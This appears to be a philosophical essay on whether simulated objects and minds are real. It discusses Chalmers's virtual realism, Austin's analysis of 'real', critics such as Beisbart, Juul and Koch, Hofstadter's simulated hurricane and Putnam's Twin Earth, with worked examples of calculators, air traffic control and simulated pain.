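Chandaria and colleagues imagine a program that imitates the logic gates of a desktop calculator. Someone types in 2 + 2, and the program displays 4. That 4 is the answer to 2 + 2, not a description of another machine's answer, and a shopkeeper could use the program to add up a bill. The ability to calculate also passes the test, because engineers have built calculators from gears as well as from silicon, and both kinds give the same sums.

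The program has to run for a simulated clock or calculator to be a real one. Grabarczyk remarks that printing the code for a clock in an article would not put a clock in the article. Similarly, a printed calculator program would not add numbers. The clock is a harder case than the calculator because it has to stay in sync with something outside itself. If a simulated town runs at ten times normal speed, its town hall clock will tell the correct time for the townspeople but be useless to anyone outside the simulation.

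The game researcher Jesper Juul thinks this way of talking makes virtual objects sound more complete than they are. In *Virtual Reality*, Juul (2019) points out that people use desktop calculators as paperweights, and could use them to open bottles or spread marmalade on toast. They can also sell them, smash them or spill orange juice on them. No virtual calculator allows all of this, because designers choose only a few features to include. Juul concludes that even the most detailed virtual object remains partly fictional.

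Juul's observation is correct, but it only shows that a virtual calculator isn't a real desktop object. It is still a real calculator, because a calculator only has to calculate. An ordinary calculator glued to a wall is also still a calculator, even though it can't be used as a paperweight. Juul's point is more serious for a simulated brain, because its designers would also have to choose which features to include, and nobody knows which ones they could safely leave out.

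Calculators, whether physical or simulated, also differ from minds because they depend partly on users to read the marks on their displays as numbers. A person's pain does not seem to depend on how anyone else interprets their brain.

A simulated poem is also a real poem. If a simulated library contains a Shakespeare sonnet and a user reads it there, the user has read the sonnet. A poem consists of certain words in a certain order, and the computer contains those words in that order. Chalmers's test does not strictly apply here, because it is about patterns of cause and effect, and the words of a sonnet do not act on one another.

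A simulated library contains real texts only if the simulation includes their words. Games often include shelves of books that are only painted spines, and a simulation might record that a character has "written a sonnet" without specifying its words, in which case there is no sonnet. Even if all the words are there, the simulated library does not contain Shakespeare's manuscript, because a manuscript, like Château Latour, has to have the right origin.

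### The air traffic controller

Two aircraft are flying straight towards each other at the same altitude. They are 30 nautical miles apart, and each is travelling at 450 knots (nautical miles per hour). The gap between them shrinks at 900 knots, which is a quarter of a mile every second. If they must stay at least 5 miles apart, they have 25 miles to spare and will reach the limit in 100 seconds.

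A program receives the positions and speeds, predicts the conflict and tells one of the aircraft to turn 30 degrees to the right. If the aircraft turns at once, the closest the two will come is their distance at the moment of the turn multiplied by the sine of half the angle:

30 × sin 15° ≈ 7.8 miles

If the program waits for a minute, the aircraft will be only 15 miles apart when the turn begins. The same instruction will then bring them within about 3.9 miles of each other, which breaks the rule.

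When the program runs with simulated aircraft, its instruction only changes some numbers. If the same code were connected to live radar and its instruction were sent to pilots by radio, two real aircraft would pass nearly 8 miles apart as a result.

Ulrich argues in *How a Simulation of a Person's Mind Can Still Think* that a simulation can have effects outside the computer's memory. For instance, a program that simulates human vision could recognise faces and decide whom to let into a building. Even a simulated fire could burn things, Ulrich adds, if its designers equipped it with acid to burn them and infrared lamps for heat. It might seem, then, that connecting any simulation to the outside world in this way could turn it into the real thing.

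But in the fire example, the acid and the lamps produce the effects. The result is dangerous equipment controlled by a computer, not a fire. Likewise, an ocean simulation connected to a hose could soak the carpet, but the water would come from the hose. Radar and radio are different from the acid, lamps and hose because a human controller depends on them too. The controller's contribution is to choose the instructions, and the program does the same. Similarly, a computer can replace the part of Harnad's thermostat that decides.

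The program does the same information processing whether or not real aircraft are involved, but it keeps real aircraft apart only if it has the right connections. Chalmers makes a similar exception for knowledge. If someone knows that it is raining and is carried, without noticing, to a place where the sun is shining, they no longer know that it is raining, although nothing in their brain has to change.

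Besides performing the information task, a human controller has legal authority and has experiences, and one of these can be present without the other. This happens every day in training exercises, where the controllers are people with experiences but have no real aircraft to exercise authority over. NATS's *What is it like to be a pseudo-pilot?* (2015) describes such exercises at Britain's main provider of air traffic control. Employees called pseudo-pilots each play the pilots of up to 20 aircraft. They talk to the controller over a headset, ask for clearances, and type the controller's instructions into a simulator, which moves the aircraft on the screen. In emergency exercises they act out a pilot's emotions, and they can add cockpit alarms or white noise to imitate a bad radio connection.

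A controller in one of these exercises has to notice conflicts and choose instructions, just as on an ordinary shift, and may find it stressful. But the instructions move no aircraft and authorise nothing. NATS explains that a clearance is an authorisation from air traffic control, and an exercise has no flight to authorise. The exercise can still have consequences outside the simulator, because every controller must do emergency training once a year to keep a licence active.

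Legal authority, like the money and contracts that Brey discusses, depends on what other people and institutions accept. A controller whose licence had lapsed could say the same words as before but would no longer be entitled to give the clearance. A government could also grant authority to a program without changing its code, or refuse it to a program that never made a mistake.

Comparing several cases shows how little one part of the job reveals about the others:

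| Case | Chooses suitable instructions | Keeps real aircraft apart | Has legal authority over them | Has experiences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed controller on duty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Licensed controller in an exercise | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Short program, simulated aircraft | Yes | No | No | Almost certainly not |
| Short program, live radar and radio | Yes | Yes | Only if the law grants it | Almost certainly not |
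| Simulated brain, live radar and radio | If it runs fast enough | If it runs fast enough | Only if the law grants it | In dispute |

The short program in the table is hardly a complete controller. It can resolve one kind of conflict, whereas the training at NATS is meant to teach people to ask the right questions when something unexpected happens. Programmers could add rules until the program handled emergencies as well as any human. At some point people might reasonably start calling it a controller, based on its work and not on whether it felt anything.

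A simulation of a controller's whole brain might be worse at the job than the short program. If the simulation runs at a tenth of normal speed, the simulated controller has the equivalent of only 10 seconds to notice the conflict and respond during the real aircraft's 100 seconds, and may well be too late. If computational functionalism is true, the slow simulation could still be conscious, and could feel the same alarm as a person who runs out of time. Success or failure at the information task therefore does not establish whether a system has experiences.

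Chalmers's test is also much harder to apply to experience than to the other examples. Anyone can check whether a calculator still works after a change of material by typing in 2 + 2. But if surgeons replaced a controller's neurons with chips that did the same local jobs, the controller would go on complaining about exhausting shifts whether or not they still felt exhausted. Those complaints would be no better as evidence of experience than the simulated person's complaint about a stubbed toe. Chalmers believes the exhaustion would continue too, but he needs a separate argument to show it.

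## What "real" can mean

The line "Simulated things are not real" turns the permissive argument into a restrictive one. But the line is incomplete, and whether it is true depends on how someone completes it.

### A real what?

J. L. Austin (1911–1960) was a professor of moral philosophy at Oxford, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012). He examined the word "real" in lectures at Berkeley in 1958, later published as *Sense and Sensibilia*. Lawlor (2017), in *Austin on Perception, Knowledge and Meaning*, summarises his finding that "real", unlike "yellow" or "horse", has no single meaning that people can specify. The word is "substantive hungry", meaning that it needs a noun, so when someone says that a thing isn't real, the natural reply is "A real what?"

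A wooden decoy is a real decoy and a real piece of wood. It is not a real duck, but that doesn't make it imaginary. In the same way, the simulated ocean is a real process in a computer, though not a real ocean. It is also a real simulation, unlike an animation in which someone drew the waves by hand.

In his essay *Other Minds*, Austin observed that scientists wisely tend to replace "Is it real?" with narrower questions, such as whether a substance is denatured. People could do the same here and ask whether the simulated ocean contains water, whether the simulated aircraft can lift 60 tonnes and, the only hard question of the three, whether the simulated brain feels anything.

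Bennett (1966), in *‘Real’*, considered Austin's account muddled and offered his own, which is also helpful. People often use a noun loosely for something that only represents the thing it names. Looking at a marble statue, someone might say "It's a dog, not a wolf." One use of "real" is to rule out this loose reading, so the test for being a real dog is the test for being a dog. Likewise, an oceanographer who points at a screen and says the ocean is warming may have to explain whether she means the real one. But if the test for real pain is just the test for pain, adding "real" to the question about a simulated brain doesn't make it easier to answer.

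Bennett also notices that the same adjective can work differently with different nouns. A plastic rose is not a rose, but a plastic plate is a plate. "Simulated" is similar, since a simulated ocean is not an ocean but a simulated calculator is a calculator. The claim that simulated things are not real is therefore no more reliable than the claim that plastic things are not real.

Austin did not resolve the whole dispute. Bennett's main objection is that facts about phrases like "a real duck" have almost no bearing on the old philosophical question of how what seems to be the case differs from what really is the case. Unlike "real", the word "really" can apply to a whole sentence and doesn't need a noun. So "Does a simulated brain really feel pain?" is a complete question, even though "Is a simulated brain real?" is not.

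Pain also causes trouble for Austin's condition, in *Other Minds*, that whatever distinguishes a real thing from a dummy must show itself in some definite circumstances, such as a test. The condition works for an oasis, because a traveller who drinks from it knows it is not a mirage. But suppose a simulated person and a biological one responded identically to every test an outsider could run. Austin's condition would then suggest that both had real pains, even if only one of them felt anything. A pain that nobody feels is hardly a pain, so either feeling a pain counts as the pain showing itself, or the condition suits oases better than pains.

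### Chalmers's five criteria

In his book *Reality+* (2022), David Chalmers accepts that "real" has several meanings and turns five of them into a checklist. Koch sets them out:

- **Existence.** A thing is real if it exists. Joe Biden passes and Santa Claus fails. Chalmers does not define existence, but he regards being perceivable and measurable as strong evidence of it.
- **Causal powers.** A thing is real if it can affect other things or they can affect it. In an interview reproduced in ISPR's *David Chalmers on VR and AI* (2019), Chalmers credits this idea to the philosopher Samuel Alexander.
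- **Independence from minds.** A thing is real if its existence doesn't depend on anyone's mind. In the same interview, Chalmers quotes the novelist Philip K. Dick, who wrote that a real thing doesn't go away when you stop believing in it.
- **Being as it seems.** A thing is real if it is roughly as people believe it to be. A mirage fails if the traveller takes it for water.
- **Genuineness.** A thing is real if it is a true case of its kind. A fake Rolex exists and keeps its place on the wrist, but it is not a real Rolex. This is the criterion that needs one of Austin's nouns.

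Chalmers does not think a thing has to meet every criterion to be real. He thinks that having causal powers or being independent of minds is usually enough, but he allows that something could be real without either.

The five-cell strip of sea passes the first four tests. An engineer can measure the charges that store the water's heights. The stored height of the middle cell affects the numbers for its neighbours and the picture on the screen. The program keeps running while its users are at lunch, although they are the reason it counts as a model of the sea rather than of air in a pipe. Anyone who knows it is a model is not under an illusion. The strip fails only the fifth test, because it isn't a genuine sea.

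To apply the tests to pain, suppose that a computer simulates a person's brain cell by cell and the simulated person stubs a toe. This differs from the suffering of a human user wearing a headset. Chalmers writes in *Finding meaning in the virtual world* that suffering in virtual reality is as real as suffering in physical reality. A biological naturalist can agree about a user bullied in a virtual world, because the user suffers with a biological brain. For the simulated person, most answers depend on whether running the right computation is enough for consciousness, so the table has two columns for pain.

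| Criterion | Simulated ocean | Simulated aircraft | Simulated pain, if the right computation is enough for consciousness | Simulated pain, if it is not enough and nothing else makes the computer conscious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exists | Yes, as a digital object | Yes, as a digital object | Yes, as a digital process that someone feels | Yes, but only as a digital process |
| Has causal powers | Yes, but it wets nothing | Yes, but it lifts no one | Yes: it makes the simulated person complain | Yes: it makes the simulated person complain |
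| Does not depend on minds | Yes | Yes | No: it lasts only while someone feels it | Yes |
| Is as it seems | Yes, to users who know it is a model | Yes, to users who know it is a model | Yes: it seems to hurt, and it does | Yes, to users who know it is only a model |
| Is a genuine case of its kind | No | No | Yes | No |

Only the row on causal powers has the same answer in both pain columns. In every other row, the answer for pain depends on one's view of consciousness.

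Adding up the answers doesn't help, because each column has four yeses and one no. A pain that really hurts fails the test of independence from minds, and so does an ordinary toothache, which exists only while somebody feels it. A mere model of pain passes that test. The toothache is no less real than the model, and Chalmers's checklist doesn't imply otherwise, because he doesn't require independence from minds.

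Many philosophers think there is no difference between seeming to feel pain and feeling it. Austin disagreed. He pointed out in *Other Minds* that people can be unsure whether a tickling sensation is exactly painful, or recognise only later that what they felt was jealousy. But people who misdescribe their feelings still have them, and the dispute is about whether the simulated person has any feelings at all.

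### The case for virtual realism

Chalmers uses the checklist to defend virtual realism, the view that objects in virtual worlds really exist. In Futures Podcast's *Virtual Reality is Genuine Reality w/ David Chalmers*, he contrasts it with the common attitude that virtual reality is a hallucination or a fiction. He thinks that virtual objects are perfectly real things that consist of computational processes. His main argument concerns their causal powers:

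1. Virtual objects can affect one another and affect users.
2. Digital objects in the computer have those powers, and nothing else does.
3. So virtual objects are digital objects.

Chalmers argues similarly about perception. If people perceive whatever causes their perceptions, and digital objects cause what a user sees in a headset, then the user sees digital objects. Experienced users know that the objects are virtual, so they are not under an illusion. He compares them to people used to mirrors, who do not mistake a reflection for a second person behind the glass.

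He makes a stronger claim about simulations that are perfect and permanent. Suppose that we have always lived in one. Chalmers, in *Précis of Reality+*, argues that oceans, trees and even photons would still be real:

1. Photons are whatever plays the photon role, which means whatever does the things that physics attributes to photons.
2. If we are in a simulation, digital entities play that role.
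3. So if we are in a simulation, photons are digital entities.

Most everyday beliefs would still be true after this discovery, because their truth depends mainly on how things in the world affect one another, and a good simulation would have roughly the same causal structure. We would have been wrong about what oceans are ultimately made of, but not about whether they exist. Chalmers (2024) names Terry Horgan and Christopher Peacocke among the philosophers who disagree and argue that the objects in such a simulation would not be real. A separate question is whether an ocean in a simulation that *we* had built could be real relative to the people inside it.

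If the photon argument worked for pain, it would show that a simulated person is in pain when a digital process plays the pain role in the simulated brain. But the argument would have to assume that pain is whatever plays the pain role, which is functionalism. That assumption is harder to accept than the corresponding one about photons, because physics describes photons entirely by what they do, whereas people also know pain by how it feels.

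In the *Précis*, Chalmers treats the claim that virtual minds are genuine minds as separate from the claim that virtual objects are real, and he does not try to derive consciousness from virtual realism in this way. He also lists the impossibility of conscious simulated people as one obstacle that could prevent a world full of them, and argues that we can't know that any such obstacle exists.

### Galaxies, props and role-play

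In *Virtual Realism*, Beisbart (2019) imagines a ten-year-old called Tina who asks for a cat for Christmas and gets a headset. When she puts it on, she sees a cat walking around a dining room, and it usually purrs when she pets it. According to Chalmers, Tina now has a virtual cat, which is a real object. Tina's father helps scientists run simulations, and she tells him that in that case he works with real virtual galaxies every day.

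Beisbart thinks that Tina is right, and considers four differences that might allow Chalmers to accept the cat but not the galaxies:

- Scientists seldom view simulated galaxies through headsets. But they could, and astronomers also study real galaxies on screens.
- Scientists usually leave a simulation alone once it has started. But Chalmers's arguments about causes and perception don't require users to intervene.
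- Some simulations contain things that nobody could see, such as quarks. But quarks are invisible outside simulations too.
- Simulated objects may have only a few features. But so do many of the objects in virtual worlds.

If none of these differences matters, virtual realism implies that there is a real digital object for every simulated galaxy, molecule and massless lever. Beisbart regards this as a disadvantage, because a theory that posits fewer things is better if all else is equal. The alternative draws on an example from the philosopher Kendall Walton, in which children in a wood agree to treat tree stumps as bears. Their game requires stumps but no additional bear-like objects. Similarly, a computer's hardware and the pictures on its screen could support make-believe about cats and galaxies without any virtual cats or galaxies existing.

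Beisbart also doubts that any object in the computer could be the virtual cat. A typical computer has only a few processors, and each works on numbers for many simulated things in turn, so no part of the hardware belongs to the cat alone. The cat corresponds to certain aspects of the computer's changing state, and an aspect of a state is not obviously an object.

Another of Beisbart's examples concerns who decides what a program contains. Computers can estimate the area of a shape by picking random points and counting how many fall inside it. Someone could describe the calculation as a simulation of throwing pebbles at the shape, although people rarely do. If the computer contains virtual pebbles, people can create virtual objects by describing calculations as simulations. If it doesn't, whether virtual objects exist depends on how users regard the program, which is awkward for anyone who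 claims that virtual objects are independent of minds.

Beisbart does not claim to have refuted virtual realism, and the objection about numbers is fairly weak. The existence of billions of simulated galaxies is easy to accept if each is only a pattern of activity in hardware that everyone already agrees exists. The pebbles are a more serious problem, especially for pain. It may not matter if a scientist can choose whether to say that her computer contains a virtual galaxy, but she could not choose whether a person in it was in agony. Anyone who thinks that a simulated brain would suffer therefore has to attribute the suffering to how the computer works rather than to how anyone describes it.

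Juul compares a virtual calculator to a theatre prop and gives an example of how much designers leave out. In a tutorial for the game-making software Unity, the user shoots at targets with a laser. The program only checks whether the user has pressed the button and whether a straight line from the headset meets a target. Even a weak real laser emits about 3 × 10¹⁶ photons a second. Juul's generous estimate is that a computer in 2018 could do 10¹³ calculations a second, which is less than one per photon.

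Juul calls such objects "half-real". The user's shot really changes the state of the program, but much of what the user imagines about the laser is fictional. The same is true of a game character's health score. A sword blow really lowers the number, and the number really determines when the character falls over, but the wound is fictional. Virtual realists can agree, since they can call the score a real digital object without thinking that the character is hurt.

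Chalmers (2020), in *The Virtual as the Digital*, replied to seven commentaries, including Beisbart's and Juul's. He still held that virtual objects are digital objects, and tried to clarify what digital objects and data structures are. He also pointed out that a virtual world involves human users as well as data structures. *Constitution of virtual objects* develops Chalmers's suggestion that virtual objects depend on digital ones for their existence. A statue depends on its bronze in this way without being the same thing as the bronze. This may answer Beisbart's doubt about what the virtual cat is. But neither a clearer account of data structures nor a theory of what virtual objects depend on would show that any virtual object has experiences.

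Koch also objects to Chalmers's view but grants much more of it, accepting for the sake of argument that the objects in a perfect and permanent simulation would meet all five criteria. If people had always lived in one, every car they had ever driven would have been digital, and digital cars would be genuine cars. But people who put on a headset for an hour can compare virtual cars with physical ones, and for them only physical cars are genuine. So the objects in today's virtual worlds meet only the first four criteria. Chalmers agrees and calls this "80% realism".

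Koch replies that ordinary make-believe meets the same four criteria. Suppose two friends dress up as Gandalf and Frodo and act out scenes from *The Lord of the Rings*. Both friends exist, they can push each other over, they don't vanish when passers-by stop watching, and they fool almost nobody. But Gandalf isn't real. Chalmers's argument about causal powers would also lead to the strange result that the person in the Gandalf costume is Gandalf, if Gandalf has the power to save Frodo and only that person has it.

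Chalmers thinks that such games are fictional because people are playing roles, and that virtual worlds need not involve role-playing. His example is two people in Second Life, an online virtual world, who talk about the weather and philosophy and then go to a concert. He asks where the fiction is. Koch adds that the two are talking in a cosy café near a beach and a waiter brings them coffee. The conversation really happens, but the café, the beach and the coffee are fictional.

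Koch's alternative, object-fictionalism, explains how claims about fictional things can still be informative. A bystander who shouts "Gandalf just saved Frodo's life!" is claiming that the two friends have just done something that counts as saving Frodo in the story. The claim would have been false if they had acted differently. An oceanographer who reports that a simulated wave has reached the wall could be making a similar claim about the computer. Her report can be true, and she can learn something about the sea from it, even if there is no wave.

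Role-play also shows that the first four criteria tell us little about pain. If the person playing Frodo groans because the story calls for it, Frodo's pain is fictional, but if the player has just twisted an ankle, the pain is real. In both cases the groan exists, makes people turn round, doesn't depend on anyone hearing it, and doesn't deceive a bystander who knows what is going on.

### Five features that simulations lack

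*The Virtual Isn't Real* does not make Koch's concession to perfect simulations. It argues that even one that nobody could currently distinguish from reality would still differ from it in five ways:

- Somebody has to program the regularities in a simulation and could change them, but people cannot reprogram the laws of nature.
- Somebody has to build the machine first, so reality is older than any simulation.
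- All machines eventually break down, so reality will outlast every simulation.
- A simulation cannot feed anyone.
- A simulation is an artefact and reality is not.

The paper illustrates the first feature with a film set where someone switches a spotlight on at sunrise and off at sunset. An observer could work out a law that predicted the light, but the person at the switch would still be causing the pattern. The paper also denies that virtual objects cause changes in one another. One house doesn't supply its neighbour with electricity just because both get it from the city, and a picture of a fist doesn't move a picture of a face just because the same computer draws both.

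This is true of pictures on a screen but not of the numbers used to draw them. In the simulated strip of sea, one stored height has a real causal effect on its neighbours, although no water is pushing water.

Having a designer, a beginning and an end does not make something unreal, since bridges have all three. The paper could reply that a bridge is a real bridge, whereas a virtual river is not a real river. But that is a point about genuineness, and Chalmers already accepts it for the virtual worlds people use today. These three features are also irrelevant to whether a simulation feels anything. If simulated brains can feel pain, one that ran for an hour and then crashed could have been in pain for that hour.

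The feature about food is more relevant to consciousness. People who spent their whole lives in headsets would still have to eat, so their experiences would depend on bodies outside the simulation. The paper concludes that there can be no cognition without nutrition. But a simulated person has no body outside the simulation, and the computer runs on electricity. To show that such a person would feel nothing, the paper would also need to defend biological naturalism, the view that experience requires metabolism or something else that living bodies do.

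### What a definition of "real" can decide

An ordinary stone meets all five of Chalmers's criteria, because it is a genuine stone that exists independently of any mind and can break a window. But it presumably feels nothing. So even if virtual realists are right that a simulated brain is a real digital object, this does not make it conscious, just as the reality of the stored wave heights does not make anything wet. *Reality Minus*, a hostile review of Chalmers's book in The New Atlantis, complains that the book's arguments for virtual minds and its reflections on virtual worlds do not support each other. The reviewer dislikes both, but someone could accept either without the other.

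Beisbart shows how virtual realism can depend on whether virtual people are conscious. Chalmers sometimes describes virtual properties by their roles in the virtual world. If virtual red had to do everything there that red does here, it would have to look red to virtual people, which Beisbart notes is possible only if they are conscious.

Something that is not a real member of one kind may still have experiences. The person in the Gandalf costume is not a real wizard but can have a real headache. Similarly, if brains have to consist of living cells, a simulated brain is not a real brain, but it does not follow that the simulated person's headaches are not real.

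Austin's question can be answered in several ways when the line "Simulated things are not real" is applied to minds. "A simulated mind is not a real object" is false if virtual realism is true. "A simulated mind is not a real biological brain" is true, but it does not imply that the simulated mind lacks experiences. "A simulated mind is not a real conscious mind" does imply that it lacks experiences, but this is the claim the restrictive argument was meant to prove.

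Some definitions of "real" would settle whether a simulated brain could have real pain. An accurate enough simulation could have it if real pain is whatever plays the role of pain, but not if real pain has to occur in a living nervous system. Other theories, such as integrated information theory, make consciousness part of what it means to exist, so that only what exists for itself exists in the fullest sense. Each of these definitions gives an answer because it includes a view of consciousness, and anyone who rejects that view has no reason to accept the definition.

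*The Virtual Isn't Real* cites a critic of Chalmers who thinks that in ordinary usage a "real" thing is one that is not simulated on a computer. This definition doesn't depend on any theory of consciousness. It implies that a simulated person's toothache is not real, even though it might still hurt.

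## Whether reality can be relative to those inside the simulation

People who call a simulated ocean dry are judging it from outside. Suppose the program also simulates a swimmer, down to the brain cells, and the swimmer dives in. The numbers that represent the swimmer's skin change, then the numbers for the nerves beneath it, and the swimmer comes up and says the water is freezing. A defender of simulated worlds can now reply that the ocean does wet the swimmer, and that nobody should have expected it to wet anything outside the simulation.

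### Hofstadter's hurricane

*A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test* (Hofstadter, 1981) gave an early version of this reply as a dialogue. Chris studies physics, Pat biology and Sandy philosophy, and they discuss Alan Turing's proposal that a machine can think if it can pass for a human in typed conversation. Pat suspects that such a machine would only be simulating thought. Chris agrees, and points out that physicists simulate atoms and galaxies without mistaking the simulations for the real thing. Sandy mentions the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a simulated hurricane, and Chris adds that its 200-mile-an-hour winds don't tear the computer's memory to bits and its rain doesn't flood the machine room.

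Sandy answers that the programmers never claimed to have made a hurricane, only to have simulated certain aspects of one. Sandy adds that a detailed enough program could also simulate people caught in the storm, who would feel its wind and rain as we would, and that the hurricane would be genuine to them. Chris protests that it still "isn't wet", however wet it might seem to simulated people.

Sandy says Chris is looking for the devastation at the wrong level. Someone who opens the computer will find no broken wires, but someone who decodes its memory will find broken links and drastically altered values. Seeing this takes what Sandy calls "computational glasses". Chris objects that with the right glasses people could call anything a hurricane. Sandy more or less accepts this, because people recognise hurricanes by their effects and not by some hidden essence.

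The definition of implementation supplies part of a better answer to Chris's objection. The decoding has to work for every input, so lowering the simulated wind speed must also reduce the decoded damage. This means that not just anything has the pattern of a hurricane, although it remains to be shown that having the pattern is enough to be a hurricane.

Sandy also compares the glasses to Morse code. A radio amateur who hears only dots and dashes will still speak of the person at the other end. Pat replies that decoding the signal reveals a real person who was there all along. There is no storm behind the simulated hurricane, so Pat calls it a "shadow hurricane". Sandy admits that it is pretty silly to call a simulated hurricane a hurricane, wavers when imagining a simulation of every atom, and then changes the subject to thought.

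Sandy's simulated people cannot help answer the students' original question of whether simulated thought is real thought. Chris used the hurricane as an example of a simulation that isn't the real thing. Anyone who replies that simulated people would *experience* the hurricane is assuming that simulated minds have experiences. Pat, who doubts this, could answer that the people in the program stay as dry as the machine room and are not aware of any rain.

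Sandy argues for simulated thought without relying on the hurricane. Several billion physically different brains all think, Sandy says, so what matters must be the abstract pattern they share, and a new medium with the same pattern would think too. Pat is willing to accept that but asks how anyone could tell that the pattern was the same.

### Parent and child worlds

Thirty years later, a similar argument broke out under dfranke's post *We are not living in a simulation*, which had pointed out that a PC simulating two Jupiter-sized spheres doesn't pull on the person at the keyboard. One commenter suggested dropping the words "real" and "simulated" and calling the two universes "parent" and "child". Neither universe's gravity affects the other. If someone playing the city-building game SimCity turns the computer upside down, the residents don't fall into the sky.

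dfranke had asked where simulated gravity takes place, and could see only two reasonable answers: at the computer, or nowhere. The commenter's answer was that it takes place on Oak Street, between the park and the corporate tower, where it is holding Sim number 13335 to the ground. To insist on a location in our own universe would be parochial. A Sim might as well conclude that dfranke doesn't exist, having combed the city from north to south without finding anyone of that name.

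The commenter called the situation "mostly symmetrical". It is not fully symmetrical because a power cut in the parent universe ends the child universe, while no disaster in the city can cut off the player's electricity. Programmers also decide how separate the two universes are. For example, one reader jokingly suggested a version of SimCity for phones with motion sensors, in which turning the phone over might well make the residents fall into the sky.

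Another commenter doubted that SimCity contains gravity at all. Whatever keeps a Sim on the pavement might have no more to do with gravity than the magnetic boots that hold an astronaut to the outside of a shuttle. This doubt is useful because a child universe contains only what its program computes. The five-cell strip of sea has heights and speeds but no value for wetness, so it would not wet a swimmer even inside the simulation. To make the swimmer wet, the programmers would have to simulate water clinging to skin and drawing heat out of it.

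If they did, the parent-and-child description would make good sense of the claim that the ocean wets the swimmer, since the numbers for the water would change the numbers for the skin in the way that water changes skin. But it would not follow that the swimmer feels wet, since a raincoat gets wet without feeling anything.

One commenter in the thread imagined adding a moon to the two spheres and said that it would experience their gravity as real. The commenter argued that however the program encoded the moon's position, its path towards the spheres would be unalterable from the moon's point of view, and that this is what being real feels like. Someone replied that this assumes that the moon has a point of view, which was what they were debating. The first commenter explained that the phrase was only a figure of speech, but then had trouble saying in what sense the motion was real without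 using it.

The phrase is unnecessary for gravity. Jupiter pulls on its actual moons even though they have no point of view either. The commenter needed to say only that the simulated moon's path depends on the simulated spheres. For feelings, however, the issue is whether anything in the simulation has a point of view, and describing how one part of the simulation affects another does not show that anything does.

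The person who objected to the moon's point of view also objected that a simple solar system amounts to a few numbers and equations, which anyone could work through on paper or in their head. If the calculation gives the moon its own point of view, writing it out seems to add nothing, because the equations and starting numbers already determine the whole path. The same reasoning would apply to every consistent set of equations, so every mathematical structure would be as real to its inhabitants as our universe is to us. People in the thread called this "Tegmark IV", after the physicist Max Tegmark, who holds that all mathematical structures physically exist.

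Tegmark would welcome that conclusion, but it is awkward for people who think that running a simulation creates its inhabitants. If the mathematics is enough for the swimmer to exist, then the swimmer exists whether or not anyone runs the simulation.

The moon's defender tried to answer the objection by appealing to causation. Someone who imagines that a leprechaun throws a ball into the air and that the ball stays up has only combined two thoughts. The throw doesn't make the ball stay up, so imagining it doesn't create a world without gravity. In a running simulation, by contrast, the stored position of the moon changes because of the stored masses of the spheres. Equations that nobody is working through have no physical states, so nothing in them causes anything.

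This does stop the argument from extending beyond computers to pure mathematics. But it also makes the child universe's reality depend on what happens in the parent universe, inside a machine that outsiders can inspect, and no longer only on how things are for the insiders.

### What the swimmer means by "ocean"

A different argument begins with the meanings of words. In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam described two men, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* calls Oscar and Toscar. Oscar lives on Earth and doesn't know that water is H₂O. Toscar, his psychological twin, lives on Twin Earth, which is exactly like Earth except that water is replaced by a liquid that looks and behaves like it in everyday conditions but has a very different molecular structure, which Putnam called XYZ. When Oscar points at a glass and says "That is water," he is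 right if the glass contains H₂O, whereas Toscar, saying the same words, is right if it contains XYZ. Nothing in their heads explains the difference, so what a word refers to must depend partly on the speaker's surroundings. Putnam thought this was true even in 1750, when no chemist on either planet could have told the liquids apart.

Putnam later applied the idea to a brain that has always been in a vat, with a computer supplying its sensations. Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, sums up the argument. The brain's word "brain" refers to things in the world it perceives, and the vat is not in that world. So if it thinks "I am a brain in a vat", its thought is false. Putnam also suggested that many of its everyday thoughts might be true, because they would be about processes in the computer.

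Chalmers agrees with the suggestion but not with Putnam's reason for it, which was that thoughts refer to whatever they are causally connected to. That rule is too loose, Chalmers objects, because a word can have plenty of causal connections and still refer to nothing. His example is "phlogiston", the substance that early chemists believed burning things gave off. His own argument, an earlier defence of his view that oceans in a lifelong simulation would be real, starts from physics:

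1. Physicists could discover a layer of computation beneath particles, and there would still be oceans.
2. Any computation detailed enough to simulate the physical world could be that layer.
3. It makes no difference how the computation is carried out, or whether somebody designed it as a simulation.
4. So if we have always lived in a simulation, our oceans are real and consist of bits.

Chalmers turns to words only after this. At the start of the film *The Matrix*, the hero, Neo, believes he has hair, but his body is lying bald in a pod, connected to a simulation. Chalmers thinks Neo's belief is true, because Neo has virtual hair, and that is what his word "hair" has always referred to.

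The same should go for a swimmer who grew up in a simulation. When the swimmer says "The ocean is real," the word "ocean" refers to the simulated ocean, and the sentence is true. When the oceanographer who runs the program says "There is no ocean in my computer," she is also right. Like Oscar and Toscar, they don't contradict each other. In *Reality+*, Chalmers also treats a simulated Earth much like Twin Earth.

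Whether a belief held inside a simulation is true can depend on the believer's history. Chalmers imagines that a scientist connected someone to a simulation only yesterday, without their noticing, and that this person now believes they are in a casino in Las Vegas. The belief is false because the person learned the name "Las Vegas" before entering the simulation and still uses it for the city outside.

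Reality is relative to those inside the simulation only in the weak sense that "ocean" refers to one thing when the swimmer uses it and another when the oceanographer does. Once they noticed this, they could agree on every fact about water, memory chips and waves.

In a reply to the philosopher Terry Horgan, Chalmers concedes that life in a simulation would involve some error. If we take experience entirely at face value, objects there would lack the colours and locations they seem to have. The sea, for example, would not have blueness as a simple quality spread over its surface. But he thinks physics has already taught us that our own sea lacks that quality too, so the swimmer would be no more deceived than we are.

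All of this requires a swimmer who means something by their words, because what a word refers to depends on the speaker as well as the surroundings. If the tide happened to leave shells that spelled OCEAN, they would not refer to the sea, however close it was.

Philosophers disagree about whether a simulated speaker means anything by its words. Searle and Dennett argued about it in The New York Review of Books after Searle reviewed Dennett's *Consciousness Explained* in 1995. Searle complained that Dennett had misread the Chinese room as an argument about conscious experience, when it was about meaning. If Searle is right that following a program is not enough for understanding, and the swimmer is only a program, the swimmer's word "ocean" refers to nothing. Dennett held that a robot built by the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman had thoughts about the world that were as real as anyone's and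 no worse for being artificial.

Even if Dennett is right about meaning, that doesn't settle whether the swimmer experiences anything. The swimmer's word might refer to the simulated ocean because of how the swimmer learned and uses it, but the swimmer might still feel nothing in the cold water.

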